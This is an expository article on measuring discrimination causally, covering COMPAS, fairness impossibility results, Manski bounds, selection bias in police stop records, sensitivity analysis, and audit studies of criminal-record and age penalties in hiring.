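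In the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, both sides cited statistics that don't explain why Black and white defendants' scores differed. ProPublica objected that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants had received worse scores than white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that its scores were well calibrated, meaning that a given prediction came true about equally often in both groups. Both could be right because, as Kilbertus explains, an imperfect tool generally can't satisfy equalised odds and calibration together when the groups reoffend at different rates.

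These measures may appeal to people partly because they read them causally. Kilbertus conjectures that most people take demographic parity to mean that belonging to a group has no effect on the decision. In causal terms, this means that no path leads from the attribute to the decision. The attribute and the decision can still be associated through a common cause, as they are for the small employer who ignored criminal records.

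### Exempting job requirements

Employment law sometimes excuses a disparity that comes from a genuine job requirement, such as a coding test for a software engineer. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) lists six properties that a measure of the disparity remaining after such exemptions should have, and proves that no associational measure has all six.

The proof needs only two of the properties: the measure should be zero if the sensitive attribute has no causal influence on the decision, and it should be positive in a particular case of hidden discrimination. In the example of this case, a website shows a job advertisement to the following people.

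| People | Share of all | See the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Men with high test scores | 1/4 | All |
| Men with low test scores | 1/4 | None |
| Women with high test scores | 1/4 | None |
| Women with low test scores | 1/4 | All |

If the test measures skill accurately, the website hides the advertisement from every skilled woman. Half the men and half the women see it, so demographic parity holds exactly, but the discrimination is obvious to anyone who knows how the test works.

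The same table could also come from a broken test. Suppose the test is accurate for men but reversed for women, so that skilled women get low scores. The website corrects for the fault and shows the advertisement to every skilled person and nobody else. If skill is equally common among men and women, gender has no influence on who sees the advertisement. A suitable measure would have to be positive when the test is accurate and zero when it is reversed for women, but any measure computed from this table has the same value in both cases.

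A reversed test is far-fetched, and the exact balance in the table again violates faithfulness. The theorem is also narrower than it may sound. Dutta and colleagues assume that nothing else in the model causes the sensitive attribute and that it is independent of all unrecorded factors. Under these assumptions, a difference between the proportions of men and women who see the advertisement would prove that gender has some influence, so only equal proportions leave the question open. When the attribute is confounded, as convictions are in the hiring example, neither equal nor unequal rates can show whether it has an influence.

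#### Choosing which errors to accept

Dutta and colleagues also compare associational measures that have some of the six properties. One is how much the decision reveals about the attribute beyond what the job requirements reveal. It is always zero when the attribute has no influence, so in their setting it never raises a false alarm. But it is also zero for the job advertisement, because seeing the advertisement reveals nothing about a person's gender.

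Comparing men and women with the same test score detects the problem with the advertisement, since every high-scoring man sees it and no high-scoring woman does. In other cases, this comparison suggests discrimination where there is none. Suppose ability is either 0 or 1, and a biased coding test gives men an extra point. The employer ignores the test, studies samples of each applicant's code and hires everyone with an ability of 1. Among applicants who score 1 on the test, all the women have an ability of 1 and all the men have an ability of 0. The employer therefore hires all of these women and none of these men, although gender has no effect on anyone's chances of being hired.

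An auditor might prefer one measure for screening many employers and another for avoiding unfounded accusations. The choice depends on the relative harm of missing discrimination and wrongly alleging it, and no measure in the comparison avoids both errors.

### How wide a range of effects the data allow

The impossibility results use pairs of stories, but we can also ask how far apart the possible answers are. In Nabi and Shpitser's hiring example, suppose the employer's records don't include gender, and an auditor knows only how many people with and without convictions the employer hired.

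For each applicant, the effect of a conviction is H(C=1) − H(C=0). The records contain only one of these two potential outcomes, and the other could be 0 or 1. For example, an applicant who was hired with a conviction either would also have been hired without it (an effect of 0) or would not have been (an effect of +1).

| Applicants | Number | Possible effect for each person |
|---|---|---|
| Hired, with a conviction | 595 | 0 or +1 |
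| Rejected, with a conviction | 9,405 | 0 or −1 |
| Hired, no conviction | 515 | 0 or −1 |
| Rejected, no conviction | 9,485 | 0 or +1 |

The average effect is highest if it is +1 for everyone in the first and last rows and 0 for everyone else. This gives (595 + 9,485) / 20,000, or +50.4 percentage points. It is lowest if the effect is −1 for everyone in the middle two rows and 0 for everyone else, which gives −(9,405 + 515) / 20,000, or −49.6 points. The true effect of −9.0 points is within this range, but so is an effect of +9.0 points, which would favour people with convictions.

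The general formula is:

−[P(H=0, C=1) + P(H=1, C=0)] ≤ total effect ≤ P(H=1, C=1) + P(H=0, C=0)

Each applicant belongs to exactly one of the four categories, so the four probabilities add up to 1, and the two limits are always 1 apart, or 100 percentage points. The range between them always includes zero, so the data alone can never rule out that convictions have no effect. In the most extreme case, an employer hires everyone with a conviction and nobody without one. The effect then can't be negative, but it could still be zero.

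The economist Charles Manski derived these limits in 1990. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) sets out the derivation, which bounds the hiring rate under each intervention separately. If everyone had a conviction, the hiring rate would be 5.95% for the half of the pool who already have one and could be anywhere from 0 to 100% for the other half, so the overall rate would be between 2.975% and 52.975%. By the same reasoning, if nobody had a conviction, the overall rate would be between 2.575% and 52.575%. The effect is the first rate minus the second, so its lower limit is 2.975 − 52.575 = −49.6 points and its upper limit is 52.975 − 2.575 = +50.4 points. These limits are sharp, meaning that no narrower range follows from the data without further assumptions. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) confirms that the interval has width 1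 (100 points) and contains zero for any outcome between 0 and 1.

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) points out that worst-case limits still exclude some values that were possible beforehand. Before seeing any records, the auditor would have had to allow for effects from −100 to +100 points, so the records cut the range in half. But *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) observes that such limits are often uninteresting in practice because they include zero.

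#### What a gender column adds

A larger sample would not narrow the range, because some potential outcomes would still be missing. Adding a column for gender would not narrow it either. If we calculate the limits separately for men and women and average them, we get −49.6 and +50.4 again. The estimate of −9.0 points depends on both the gender column and the assumption that gender is the only confounder.

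Knowing the confounder is also of little use without data on how it relates to hiring. Suppose the auditor knows that gender is the only confounder, that half the applicants are men, and that 99% of men and 1% of women have convictions, but has no data on gender and hiring together. The possible effects then range from −49.1 to +49.9 points. The effect depends almost entirely on how many of the 100 men without convictions and the 100 women with them were hired, which the auditor doesn't know.

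The ends of these ranges are possible only if employers behave very strangely. To reach +50.4 points, the employer would have to be one who would have hired all 9,485 rejected applicants without convictions if they had been convicted. We can dismiss this possibility because of what we know about employers. Researchers can use such knowledge to narrow the ranges, for example by assuming that a conviction never helps an applicant get hired.

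### What the theorems don't show

Comparing hiring rates can still be useful despite these results, and it may be enough for people who care mainly about equal outcomes. Hardt and colleagues describe their measure as a way of "measuring unfairness, rather than proving fairness". They want a violation to prompt a closer look at the particular case, and they don't treat either passing or failing as proof.

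The theorems still allow data to rule out some causal explanations. Suppose someone claims that, in the education example, convictions affect hiring only by interrupting people's schooling, and that the three variables have no unrecorded common causes. The algorithm would then have to hire people with the same education at the same rate, whatever their criminal records. It hires 5% of high school graduates with convictions and 30% of those without, so the claim is false. The data can answer some particular questions like this one, even though Kilbertus and colleagues proved that no measure works in general.

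We can answer many more questions once we add assumptions. The hiring rates in the table of 1,000 applicants are ambiguous on their own, but they imply an effect of −14 points if we assume that education comes first and is the only confounder.

Causal measures depend on these assumptions just as much. An auditor who applied the adjustment formula to the education table would report a penalty of 14 points even if the conviction-first story were true and the total effect were almost zero. Kilbertus and colleagues accept that their approach works only if someone can build a valid causal graph. They consider the attempt useful because it puts the assumptions in writing, where others can challenge them.

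## When adding the confounder to the comparison repairs it

The obvious repair is to compare applicants with and without convictions separately for men and women. In the hiring example, this reveals the penalty: 6% of men with convictions are hired, compared with 20% of men without them, and the corresponding rates for women are 1% and 5%. The repair works because gender is the only confounder, so conditional ignorability holds within each gender.

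Nabi and Shpitser give two reasons why this repair does not always work. Analysts cannot measure every relevant variable, and a hiring rate under intervention may be a more complicated function of the data than the hiring rate within some group.

For example, suppose the records don't include gender, but we know that a conviction affects hiring only by leaving a gap in someone's work history, and that gender affects gaps only through convictions. Let M be 1 for applicants with a gap. Pearl's front-door formula then gives the rate under intervention:

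P(H=1 | do(C=c)) = Σ_m P(M=m | C=c) Σ_c′ P(H=1 | M=m, C=c′) P(C=c′)

If convictions raise the share of applicants with gaps by 60 percentage points, and a gap lowers the hiring rate by 15 points on average among people with the same criminal record, the total effect of convictions on the hiring rate is 0.60 × (−15), or −9 points. Comparing applicants within a single group would not give this number.

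### Weighting by the confounder

With many confounders, dividing applicants into groups soon leaves too few people in each. *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis* (Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues, 2016) instead uses weights based on propensity scores. A propensity score is the probability that someone belongs to the group under study, given the confounders. In the hiring example, it is the probability of having a conviction, which is 99% for a man and 1% for a woman.

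Their method gives each person outside the group a weight of e/(1 − e), where e is the propensity score. Each man without a conviction therefore gets a weight of 99, and each woman without one gets a weight of 1/99. After weighting, the applicants without convictions have the same mix of men and women as those with convictions, and their hiring rate is 0.99 × 20% + 0.01 × 5% = 19.85%. The actual rate for applicants with convictions is 5.95%, so their penalty is 13.9 percentage points, the same as the effect of treatment on the treated.

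But Qureshi and colleagues also advise analysts to remove variables that are proxies for group membership, such as those with a correlation above 95%. Gender and convictions have a correlation of 0.98 in this example, so an analyst who followed the advice would drop the only confounder and be left with the misleading comparison of 5.95% and 5.15%. Removing proxies helps avoid scores close to 0 or 1, which leave few comparable people. Here the estimate depends on just 100 men without convictions. But the advice also removes a confounder when the confounding is strongest.

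### Variables to leave out

Qureshi and colleagues suggest starting with variables that are strongly correlated with both the group and the decision, then letting an expert make the final choice. The expert is essential because mediators have the same correlations as confounders. In their introduction, they describe job qualifications as a confounder of gender and hiring, but qualifications can't influence someone's gender at birth, so they are more plausibly a mediator.

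Controlling for a mediator can hide an effect. Suppose an employer ignores criminal records but dislikes gaps in work histories. It hires 20% of men without a gap and 4% of men with one. Of the men with convictions, 80% have a gap, compared with 20% of the others. The employer therefore hires 7.2% of men with convictions and 16.8% of men without. If nothing confounds this comparison, the total effect of a conviction is −9.6 percentage points. But an analyst who controls for work history, the mediator, would find no difference between the two groups.

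The zero correctly measures the direct effect, and so disparate treatment, but it would be the wrong result in a disparate impact case. If race replaced convictions in this example, the suspect practice would be rejecting people with gaps, and controlling for gaps would exclude the very harm the comparison was meant to measure. This error is called included variable bias.

An analyst testing for disparate impact should control only for things the job justifies, such as a driving licence for a delivery driver. This means judging what counts as a business necessity before running the analysis. Leaving out every doubtful variable could omit an important one that measures real ability to do the job.

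#### Comparing only the applicants who were interviewed

Controlling for a variable can also create an association. Suppose 1,000 men with convictions and 1,000 men without apply for jobs, and half of each group have strong references. The employer interviews every man without a conviction, but interviews men with convictions only if their references are strong.

| Men | Number | Interviewed | Hired |
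|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction, strong reference | 500 | 500 | 125 |
| Conviction, weak reference | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| No conviction, strong reference | 500 | 500 | 200 |
| No conviction, weak reference | 500 | 500 | 50 |

The employer hires 25% of the interviewed men with convictions (125 of 500) and 25% of those without (250 of 1,000). But of all the men who applied, it hires 12.5% of those with convictions and 25% of those without. It also penalises convictions at the interview stage, where it hires 25% of men with convictions and strong references but 40% of men with equally strong references and no conviction.

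Convictions and references are unrelated among all the applicants but related among the men who got interviews, because everyone with a conviction needed a strong reference to get one. Statisticians call the interview a collider because the conviction and the reference both affect who gets one. An analyst whose records start with the interviews has conditioned on the collider without choosing to. Adding gender to the comparison would not help, because all the applicants are men.

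### Police records that start with a stop

Police records have the same problem, because they usually cover only the people officers stop, not everyone officers see. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) studies how this affects estimates of racial discrimination. Suppose officers stop white people only for serious offences such as assault, but stop Black people for jaywalking too. The white people they stop will then have done more serious things on average, and officers may use force against them more often, even if they treat Black people worse in identical circumstances.

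Knox and colleagues try to correct the estimates using four main assumptions:

- Every use of force appears in the records.
- Officers never stop a white person in circumstances where they would let a minority civilian pass.
- Force is at least as likely in encounters where officers would stop anyone as in those where they would stop only a minority civilian.
- Given the recorded circumstances, officers encounter minority and white civilians in comparable situations.

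The last assumption is strong, and nobody can test it without data on people whom the police saw but didn't stop. Knox and colleagues want to show that the records are misleading even if the assumption is true, and they don't insist that it is.

The correction depends on ρ, the share of stops of minority civilians that officers would not have made if the person had been white. A standard comparison assumes that stopped minority civilians, had they been white, would have experienced force as often as stopped white people do. But a share ρ of them would have walked on and experienced none. The effect of race on the minority civilians who were stopped is therefore:

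effect = difference in recorded force rates + ρ × force rate among stopped white people

Knox and colleagues applied this to about five million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2003 and 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had analysed earlier. They took ρ = 0.32 from a study that compared stops with previous arrests. A different method, based on how often stops turned up evidence of a crime, implied that ρ was at least 0.34.

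The police used force against Black and Hispanic civilians 779,894 times in these records. The standard method attributes about 75,000 of these incidents, or 10%, to race, while the corrected method attributes about 307,000, or 39%. We can roughly derive the 39% from the 10%. The standard method implies that police would have used force 90% as often if the people they stopped had been white. But only 68% of those stops would have happened, so the number of uses of force would have been 0.90 × 0.68, or 61%, of the recorded total. The other 39% is attributed to race.

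Knox and colleagues also estimated the average effect for everyone who was stopped, though the data can only narrow it to a range. Per 1,000 encounters, the standard method finds 3.9 extra handcuffings of Black civilians and 0.4 of Hispanic civilians, while the corrected figures are at least 15.5 and 13.0. An *Erratum* (2020) lowered the minimum number of extra times officers pushed Hispanic suspects against a wall from 26 to 22 per 1,000, compared with 2.4 under the standard method. The *Corrigendum* by Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026) reports that their code had used a ρ of 0.35 for Black civilians in the main table, which changed the results only slightly.

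### The dispute over selection

#### Can the standard method exaggerate discrimination?

Knox and colleagues conclude that the standard method understates discrimination. *bias both ways*, a note on the political scientist Macartan Humphreys's website, shows that this conclusion can depend on their third assumption. Its example has equal numbers of diligent and lazy officers.

| Officers | Stop minority, white civilians | Use force on those stopped |
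|---|---|---|
| Diligent | 60%, 50% | 20%, 10% |
| Lazy | 20%, 10% | 90%, 10% |

With equal numbers of minority and white civilians, officers use force in 37.5% of recorded stops of minority civilians and 10% of those of white civilians, a difference of 27.5 points. The average effect among everyone stopped is smaller, about 26 points. The third assumption fails because lazy officers, who are violent towards minorities, make half of the discriminatory stops but only a sixth of the stops that would have happened anyway.

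This criticism applies to the figures per 1,000 encounters but not to the estimate of 39%, because the formula for stopped minority civilians doesn't use the third assumption. In the example with lazy officers, a quarter of the stops of minority civilians are discriminatory, so the effect on the people stopped is 27.5 + 0.25 × 10, or 30 points, and the standard method still understates it. The 39% does depend on ρ and on the other three assumptions.

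#### How many people the police see

Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, estimated the effect of race over all encounters, including those that did not lead to a stop. If force requires a stop, its probability is the probability of a stop times the probability of force once stopped. Bayes' rule then gives:

causal risk ratio = recorded risk ratio × (odds that a stopped person is Black) / (odds that a person the police see is Black)

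In the New York records, stopped Black people were 1.29 times as likely as stopped white people to experience force. After the correction, the ratio rose to 13.6 when Zhao and colleagues estimated whom the police encounter from a population survey of the New York area, and to 32.3 when they used a national survey of contact with the police.

Neither survey counts the people officers see. The main estimates also don't adjust for time, place or behaviour, so they may attribute to race some stops that have other causes. Knox and colleagues distrust population figures for this purpose because the police often stop people who live elsewhere. The correction is probably in the right direction, but the two answers differ by more than a factor of two, so the result depends heavily on the missing count.

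For traffic stops, Knox and colleagues propose photographing every passing car with highway cameras and matching the licence plates to police records. Researchers would then know who was not stopped, and could adjust for most of what an officer can see before a stop.

#### Separate decisions by police and prosecutors

*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) defends the standard method for a narrower question. When a prosecutor decides whether to charge someone, the arrest has already happened. Even if the arrest was discriminatory, researchers can ask whether the prosecutor would have decided differently if the case file had described a person of another race.

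The key condition is subset ignorability. Among arrested people with the same recorded characteristics, the decisions a prosecutor would make under each description of a person's race must be unrelated to that person's actual race. The condition holds if the prosecutor sees only the case file and the researchers have all of it. In simulations, Gaebler and colleagues recovered the correct effect when they included the officer's report and underestimated discrimination when they left it out.

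They then examined 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. Prosecutors charged 51% of Black people and 50% of white people. After adjustment for criminal history, the alleged offence and other details, the rate for Black people was 0.8 percentage points lower than for white people (95% confidence interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher). In a similar analysis by gender, men were 2.5 points more likely to be charged than comparable women.

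In *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020), Knox, Lowe and Mummolo reply that subset ignorability is implausible for police use of force. The same officer decides whether to stop someone and whether to use force, and the officer's suspicion influences both decisions but does not appear in the records. If stops are also discriminatory, subset ignorability holds only when selection bias and omitted-variable bias happen to cancel exactly, which is the kind of coincidence that faithfulness rules out.

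The two positions are largely compatible. Gaebler and colleagues accept that force by a single officer is a hard case, and a prosecutor working from a complete file comes much closer to meeting their condition. The two sides also measure different things. If an officer stops a Black person for jaywalking and then uses force as they would against anyone else they had stopped, Knox and colleagues' main measure counts the force as an effect of race, while Gaebler and colleagues' measure does not.

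### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

Even a complete-looking file may omit something important. Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose an unrecorded factor raises an applicant's chance of being hired by d, whether or not they have a conviction, and is more common by k among people with convictions. If nothing else confounds the comparison, then:

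observed difference = effect of a conviction + d × k

A factor can hide a penalty of nine percentage points only if d × k is 0.09. If the factor is 30 points more common among people with convictions, it would have to raise the hiring rate by 30 points. If it were only 10 points more common, it would have to raise the rate by 90 points, which is hard to imagine.

In the hiring example, gender is easily strong enough. The share of men is 98 percentage points higher among applicants with convictions than among those without. Men's advantage over women is 5 points among applicants with convictions and 15 points among those without, an average of 10. A simple average works here because the two groups are the same size. Multiplying this average by the difference in the share of men gives 0.10 × 0.98, or 9.8 points, which is exactly the spurious part of the difference.

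The difference between 5 and 15 matters, however, because a factor with the same effect in both groups could not hide a nine-point penalty at such low hiring rates. Applicants with neither the factor nor a conviction would have a hiring rate of at most 5.15%, so a conviction could not lower it by nine points. An auditor who finds that d × k is large enough should therefore check that the implied hiring rates are possible.

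The same arithmetic can test the finding about prosecutors. Gaebler and colleagues mention that a researcher's files might lack witness statements. Suppose a statement raises the chance of a charge by 30 percentage points, and the share of cases with a statement is 20 points higher for white people than for Black people. This would lower the observed difference by 6 points, so the estimate of −0.8 would conceal a penalty of 5.2 points for Black people. Someone who knows the office could judge whether such an imbalance is plausible.

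An auditor can also use a limit on confounding to narrow the range of possible effects. With no gender data and no assumptions, the possible effects of a conviction span 100 points. If the auditor is confident that confounding shifts the observed difference of +0.8 points by at most 10 points either way, the effect must be between −9.2 and +10.8. The true effect of −9.0 is just inside this range, but the auditor still could not tell whether convictions help or hurt.

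### Recent methods for sensitivity and bounds

*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) builds a sensitivity test into an audit of lending models. An institution must first publish a causal graph that marks which paths are disallowed. The audit then estimates a "causal harm rate", the share of people whose decision would change if their sensitive attribute changed along those paths. To test the result, the audit adds a hidden binary confounder at four strengths, from 0 to 1.5, and re-estimates the rate each time.

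One test simulated direct discrimination by gender among 10,000 synthetic loan applicants. The harm rate was 43%, and even with the strongest confounder the lower end of the 95% interval stayed at about 21%, well above the 5% threshold. In a dataset of 1,000 German loan records, the harm rate was 20.4% and the lower end never fell below 17.2%.

These limits cover only the one type of confounder that Kareem and Çeliktaş tried, at strengths up to 1.5. They also require the right causal graph. When Kareem and Çeliktaş left out the direct arrow from gender to the decision in the synthetic data, the estimated harm rate fell from 43% to 1.2%. They also report a harm rate of 39% when a lender penalises applicants over 55, supposedly because age is a proxy for gender. This is puzzling because gender has no influence on age in their equations.

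They also argue that demographic parity understates harm in the German data, because the gap in approval rates is only 8.7 points. But the harm rate counts every decision that would change, in either direction, while changes in opposite directions cancel out in the approval gap, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

#### Bounds for COMPAS

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, allow for hidden confounders without fixing their strength. Their method has three steps:

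1. An algorithm finds the causal graphs that fit the statistical independences in the data, and the analyst discards those that contradict background knowledge.
2. A sampling procedure generates many causal models that fit both the data and a remaining graph. A hidden variable needs only a limited number of states, such as 17 when it involves four binary variables, so the search is manageable.
3. The analyst computes the effect in each model and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

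They applied this to COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and estimated effects on the probability of a risk score above 5 out of 10. The ranges below are in percentage points, with signs chosen so that the three parts add up to the observed difference.

| Comparison | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants and others | 0 | 0 | +23.5 to +27.7 | +25.4 |
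| Over 30 and under 30 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to +31.6 | −20.2 |
| Men and women | 0 | −2.0 to +16.6 | −12.8 to +15.2 | +6.3 |

The ranges for age and sex are mostly wide. The range for the spurious part for age is 58 points wide in these results, although Rho and colleagues give its width as 42 points elsewhere in the paper. The ranges leave out the most extreme 5% of sampled models and depend on how the procedure samples models, so even these are not worst-case limits.

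The range for race is only about four points wide because of what the graph assumes. Rho and colleagues' graph has no causal path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects are zero by assumption and the spurious part has to account for the whole observed difference. If race affects how police or courts treat people, and therefore their number of prior offences, the graph is wrong and we can't use the narrow range to estimate the spurious part. Nabi and Shpitser's graph did allow a direct effect of race.

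## What experiments and audits show

An experiment can measure the penalty for a conviction without a causal graph. Researchers can't assign real convictions at random, but they can invent job applicants, randomly choose which ones report a conviction, and count how many employers reply to each group. In these audit studies, a reported conviction is unrelated to gender, schooling or anything else about the applicant, so none of the difference in replies comes from confounding. This design is close to the trial that Nabi and Shpitser imagine.

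### Audits that assign a criminal record

Pager (2003), in *The Mark of a Criminal Record*, sent four male students, a white pair and a Black pair, to apply in person for entry-level jobs in Milwaukee in 2001. One member of each pair told employers he had a felony conviction for possessing cocaine with intent to distribute and had spent 18 months in prison. The partners swapped roles every week, so differences between them in looks or manner could not explain the result. The white pair applied to 150 employers and the Black pair to 200 others.

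For *The Effect of Criminal Records on Access to Employment* (2017), Agan and Starr sent 2,655 fictitious online applications to chain businesses in New Jersey and New York City, mostly restaurants and shops, whose application forms asked about criminal records. The applicants were all men in their early twenties, and a random half reported a single minor, non-violent felony from about two years earlier.

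The table shows the share of applicants whom employers called back.

| Study and applicants | Without a record | With a record | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pager, white men | 34% | 17% | 0.50 |
| Pager, Black men | 14% | about 5% | 0.36 |
| Agan and Starr, white men | 14.0% | 8.3% | 0.59 |
| Agan and Starr, Black men | 13.1% | 8.6% | 0.66 |

All four ratios are well below four fifths. Pager's are lower, possibly because the invented crime was more serious. Wisconsin already restricted the use of convictions in hiring when Pager ran the audit, so the penalty might have been larger in a state without such a law.

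Agan and Starr had expected employers to object more to theft than to drug offences, but callback rates for the two were almost identical. A criminal record reduced callbacks proportionally more for Black applicants than for white ones in Milwaukee, but not in New York and New Jersey. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Not every employer in Milwaukee objected to a criminal record. A cleaning company tried to discourage the white tester without a record by warning him about the dirty work, then offered his partner with a record a job on the spot. The callback rates average over employers like this one and others who lost interest as soon as they reached the question about convictions.

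#### Confounding that exaggerates the penalty

Pager ran the experiment because earlier researchers had disagreed about survey data and administrative records. People who have been in prison are less likely to have a job, but some economists attributed almost all of this gap to traits such as drug abuse or poor social skills, which can lead both to prison and to unemployment. They estimated the effect of prison itself at 0% to 4%. If they were right about the traits, the spurious part of the gap has the same sign as the penalty and makes it look bigger, whereas in Nabi and Shpitser's example it has the opposite sign and hides the penalty.

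Confounding by race would probably exaggerate the penalty for a criminal record too. Suppose half of all applicants are white, and 10% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants have a record. With Pager's callback rates, employers would call back 8% of applicants with records and about 25% of those without, a ratio of 0.32. A trial that assigned records at random in the same pool would give 11% and 24%, a ratio of 0.46. For race to hide the penalty completely, white applicants would have to make up at least three quarters of the people with records and at most 15% of everyone else. In the United States, Black men are much more likely than white men to have been in prison, which would make the penalty look larger instead.

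### The effect of a stated record

These audits measure the effect of telling an employer about a criminal record. A real conviction can also damage an applicant's chances in ways that an invented one does not.

Pager deliberately removed the difference in work experience that 18 months in prison would normally cause. The tester with the record claimed six months of work in prison, and his partner claimed to have finished school a year later, so both had the same amount of experience. In causal terms, Pager held a mediator fixed and measured a direct effect. The total effect of prison would also include the lost experience and the loss of access to jobs that the law closes to people with felony convictions, such as some in health care and childcare. Pager left those jobs out of the sample.

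Agan and Starr varied the work history separately, giving a random half of their applicants a one-year gap between jobs. According to *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, a summary of the full experiment by the poverty research centre J-PAL, the gap made no difference to callbacks. The indirect effect through a short gap therefore seems to be small at the callback stage, at least for entry-level jobs in shops and restaurants.

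Both studies also measure only callbacks. Pager cites an audit of age discrimination in which about three quarters of the unequal treatment happened by this stage, and expected the same share or more for criminal records. But some employers look into an applicant's past only after the interview. Before New Jersey and New York City restricted questions about criminal records, only 36% of Agan and Starr's applications went to employers who asked about them on the form. At those employers, a record lowered the callback rate by 5.1 percentage points. Averaged over all the employers in the experiment, including those who could not yet know about the record, the drop would be about 1.8 points. Employers who run a background check after the interview may penalize applicants at that point instead.

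Real applicants may also hide a criminal record on the form, and Pager acknowledges that the audit could overstate the harm to those who do.

#### When employers cannot ask

In the full experiment for *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 job applications before and after the two places passed "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about convictions on the first form. Before the laws, employers who asked the question called back white applicants 0.8 percentage points more often than Black applicants. J-PAL reports that the gap at these employers was 4.4 points afterwards. Callbacks rose a lot for white applicants with records and fell for Black applicants without records.

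Employers who could no longer see convictions probably guessed at them from race and overestimated the real difference in conviction rates between the groups. Removing this sensitive attribute from the form prevented a direct penalty at this stage but led employers to rely more on race.

### Audits that vary gender as well

Gender can hide the penalty in the hiring example only because the employer strongly prefers men. *Criminal Stigma, Race, Gender, and Employment* (Decker, Spohn and colleagues, 2014) provides some evidence on whether real employers have this preference. The researchers sent more than 6,000 online applications for entry-level jobs in the names of Black, white and Hispanic men and women. Half the résumés mentioned time in prison. They also sent 12 testers to apply in person at about 60 restaurants and other food businesses.

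The totals below are sums of the counts that Decker and colleagues give for each race and level of education. A favourable reply is an invitation to talk further or a job offer.

| Applications | Favourable replies without a record | Favourable replies with a record | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, online | 124 of 1,554 (8.0%) | 107 of 1,554 (6.9%) | 0.86 |
| Women, online | 136 of 1,545 (8.8%) | 109 of 1,545 (7.1%) | 0.80 |
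| Men, in person | 24 of 131 (18.3%) | 14 of 135 (10.4%) | 0.57 |
| Women, in person | 24 of 127 (18.9%) | 18 of 125 (14.4%) | 0.76 |

The online penalties are much smaller than in the other two audits. The difference could easily be due to chance for men and is borderline significant for women. The penalty for men who applied in person is closer to Agan and Starr's and was statistically significant in the researchers' model, but it is based on 38 favourable replies. Some testers in the in-person test left and had to be replaced, and another described visits that could not have happened, so the researchers threw out the doubtful applications.

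Women did slightly better than men in all four comparisons. The comparison between the sexes is rough because Decker and colleagues analysed men and women separately, but it shows no sign of the preference for men that the hiring example depends on. If we apply the four online reply rates to Nabi and Shpitser's pool, where 99% of men and 1% of women have convictions, the observed rates would be 6.9% with a conviction and 8.8% without, a ratio of 0.78. A trial would give 7.0% and 8.4%, a ratio of 0.83. Even with these extreme conviction rates, confounding by gender makes the conviction penalty look only slightly larger than it is. Other employers may well prefer men, especially for manual work, but an auditor can't assume that they do.

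Decker and colleagues also surveyed managers at the businesses where the testers had applied. They showed each manager one résumé, with the applicant's sex and record chosen at random, and asked whether the manager would contact this person for an interview.

| Applicant on the résumé | Would contact |
|---|---|
| Man without a record | 13 of 15 |
| Man with a record | 8 of 14 |
| Woman without a record | 7 of 8 |
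| Woman with a record | 3 of 10 |

Decker and colleagues suggest that employers may punish women twice, once for breaking the law and once for failing to behave as they expect women to. But only 18 managers saw a woman's résumé. When the testers applied in person at the same group of businesses, a criminal record did less harm to women than to men.

### Both kinds of measure on the same data

An audit with a known random design can also be used to check associational measures. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) used data from an audit of age discrimination in which researchers sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 real job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30, compared with 14% of those aged about 50 or 65.

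The résumés were otherwise comparable, so the five-point difference in callback rates estimates the effect of age. Comparing callback rates is therefore a sound test of these employers. Problems arose when Sariola and colleagues trained software to copy the employers' decisions and then tested it.

They first tried the common remedy of deleting rejected older applicants from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. They then compared false positive rates, meaning the share of employer-rejected applicants whom the software would have called back. Equal false positive rates are one of the two conditions of equalised odds, here with the employer's decision treated as the true outcome. When the software was a random forest, the rate was 3.1 percentage points higher for older applicants, so the remedy seemed to have overcorrected.

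But the employers' decisions were themselves discriminatory, so they are a poor standard for deciding which callbacks are mistakes. In the paper's example, the software selects 30 of 100 younger applicants whom employers rejected and 20 of 100 such older applicants. If all these selections count as mistakes, the gap is 10 points. Suppose also that 20 other younger applicants got callbacks only because of their age, and the software selected 15 of them. Counting those 15 as mistakes too gives the younger group 45 mistakes out of 120. If 20 of the rejected older applicants deserved callbacks, and 15 of them were among those the software selected, the older group has only 5 mistakes out of 80. The gap is then 31 points.

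Sariola and colleagues corrected the test data in a similar way. They estimated how much each applicant's chances depended on age, then changed individual callbacks and rejections until the two age groups had equal rates. Judged against the corrected data, the same random forest had a false positive rate 4.2 points higher for younger applicants. A neural network had a gap of 9.5 points. Correcting the training data as well reduced the random forest's gap to 1.7 points.

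The corrected data are estimates, and no one knows which applicants the employers would have chosen without bias. The method counts a callback as undeserved if a younger applicant seemed to benefit greatly from being young. Software that learned from the same employers is likely to select many of these applicants, which could inflate the gap. The paper's text also describes giving callbacks to the older applicants whose age hurt them most, but the printed algorithm picks those for whom being younger would have helped least, which may be a misprint.

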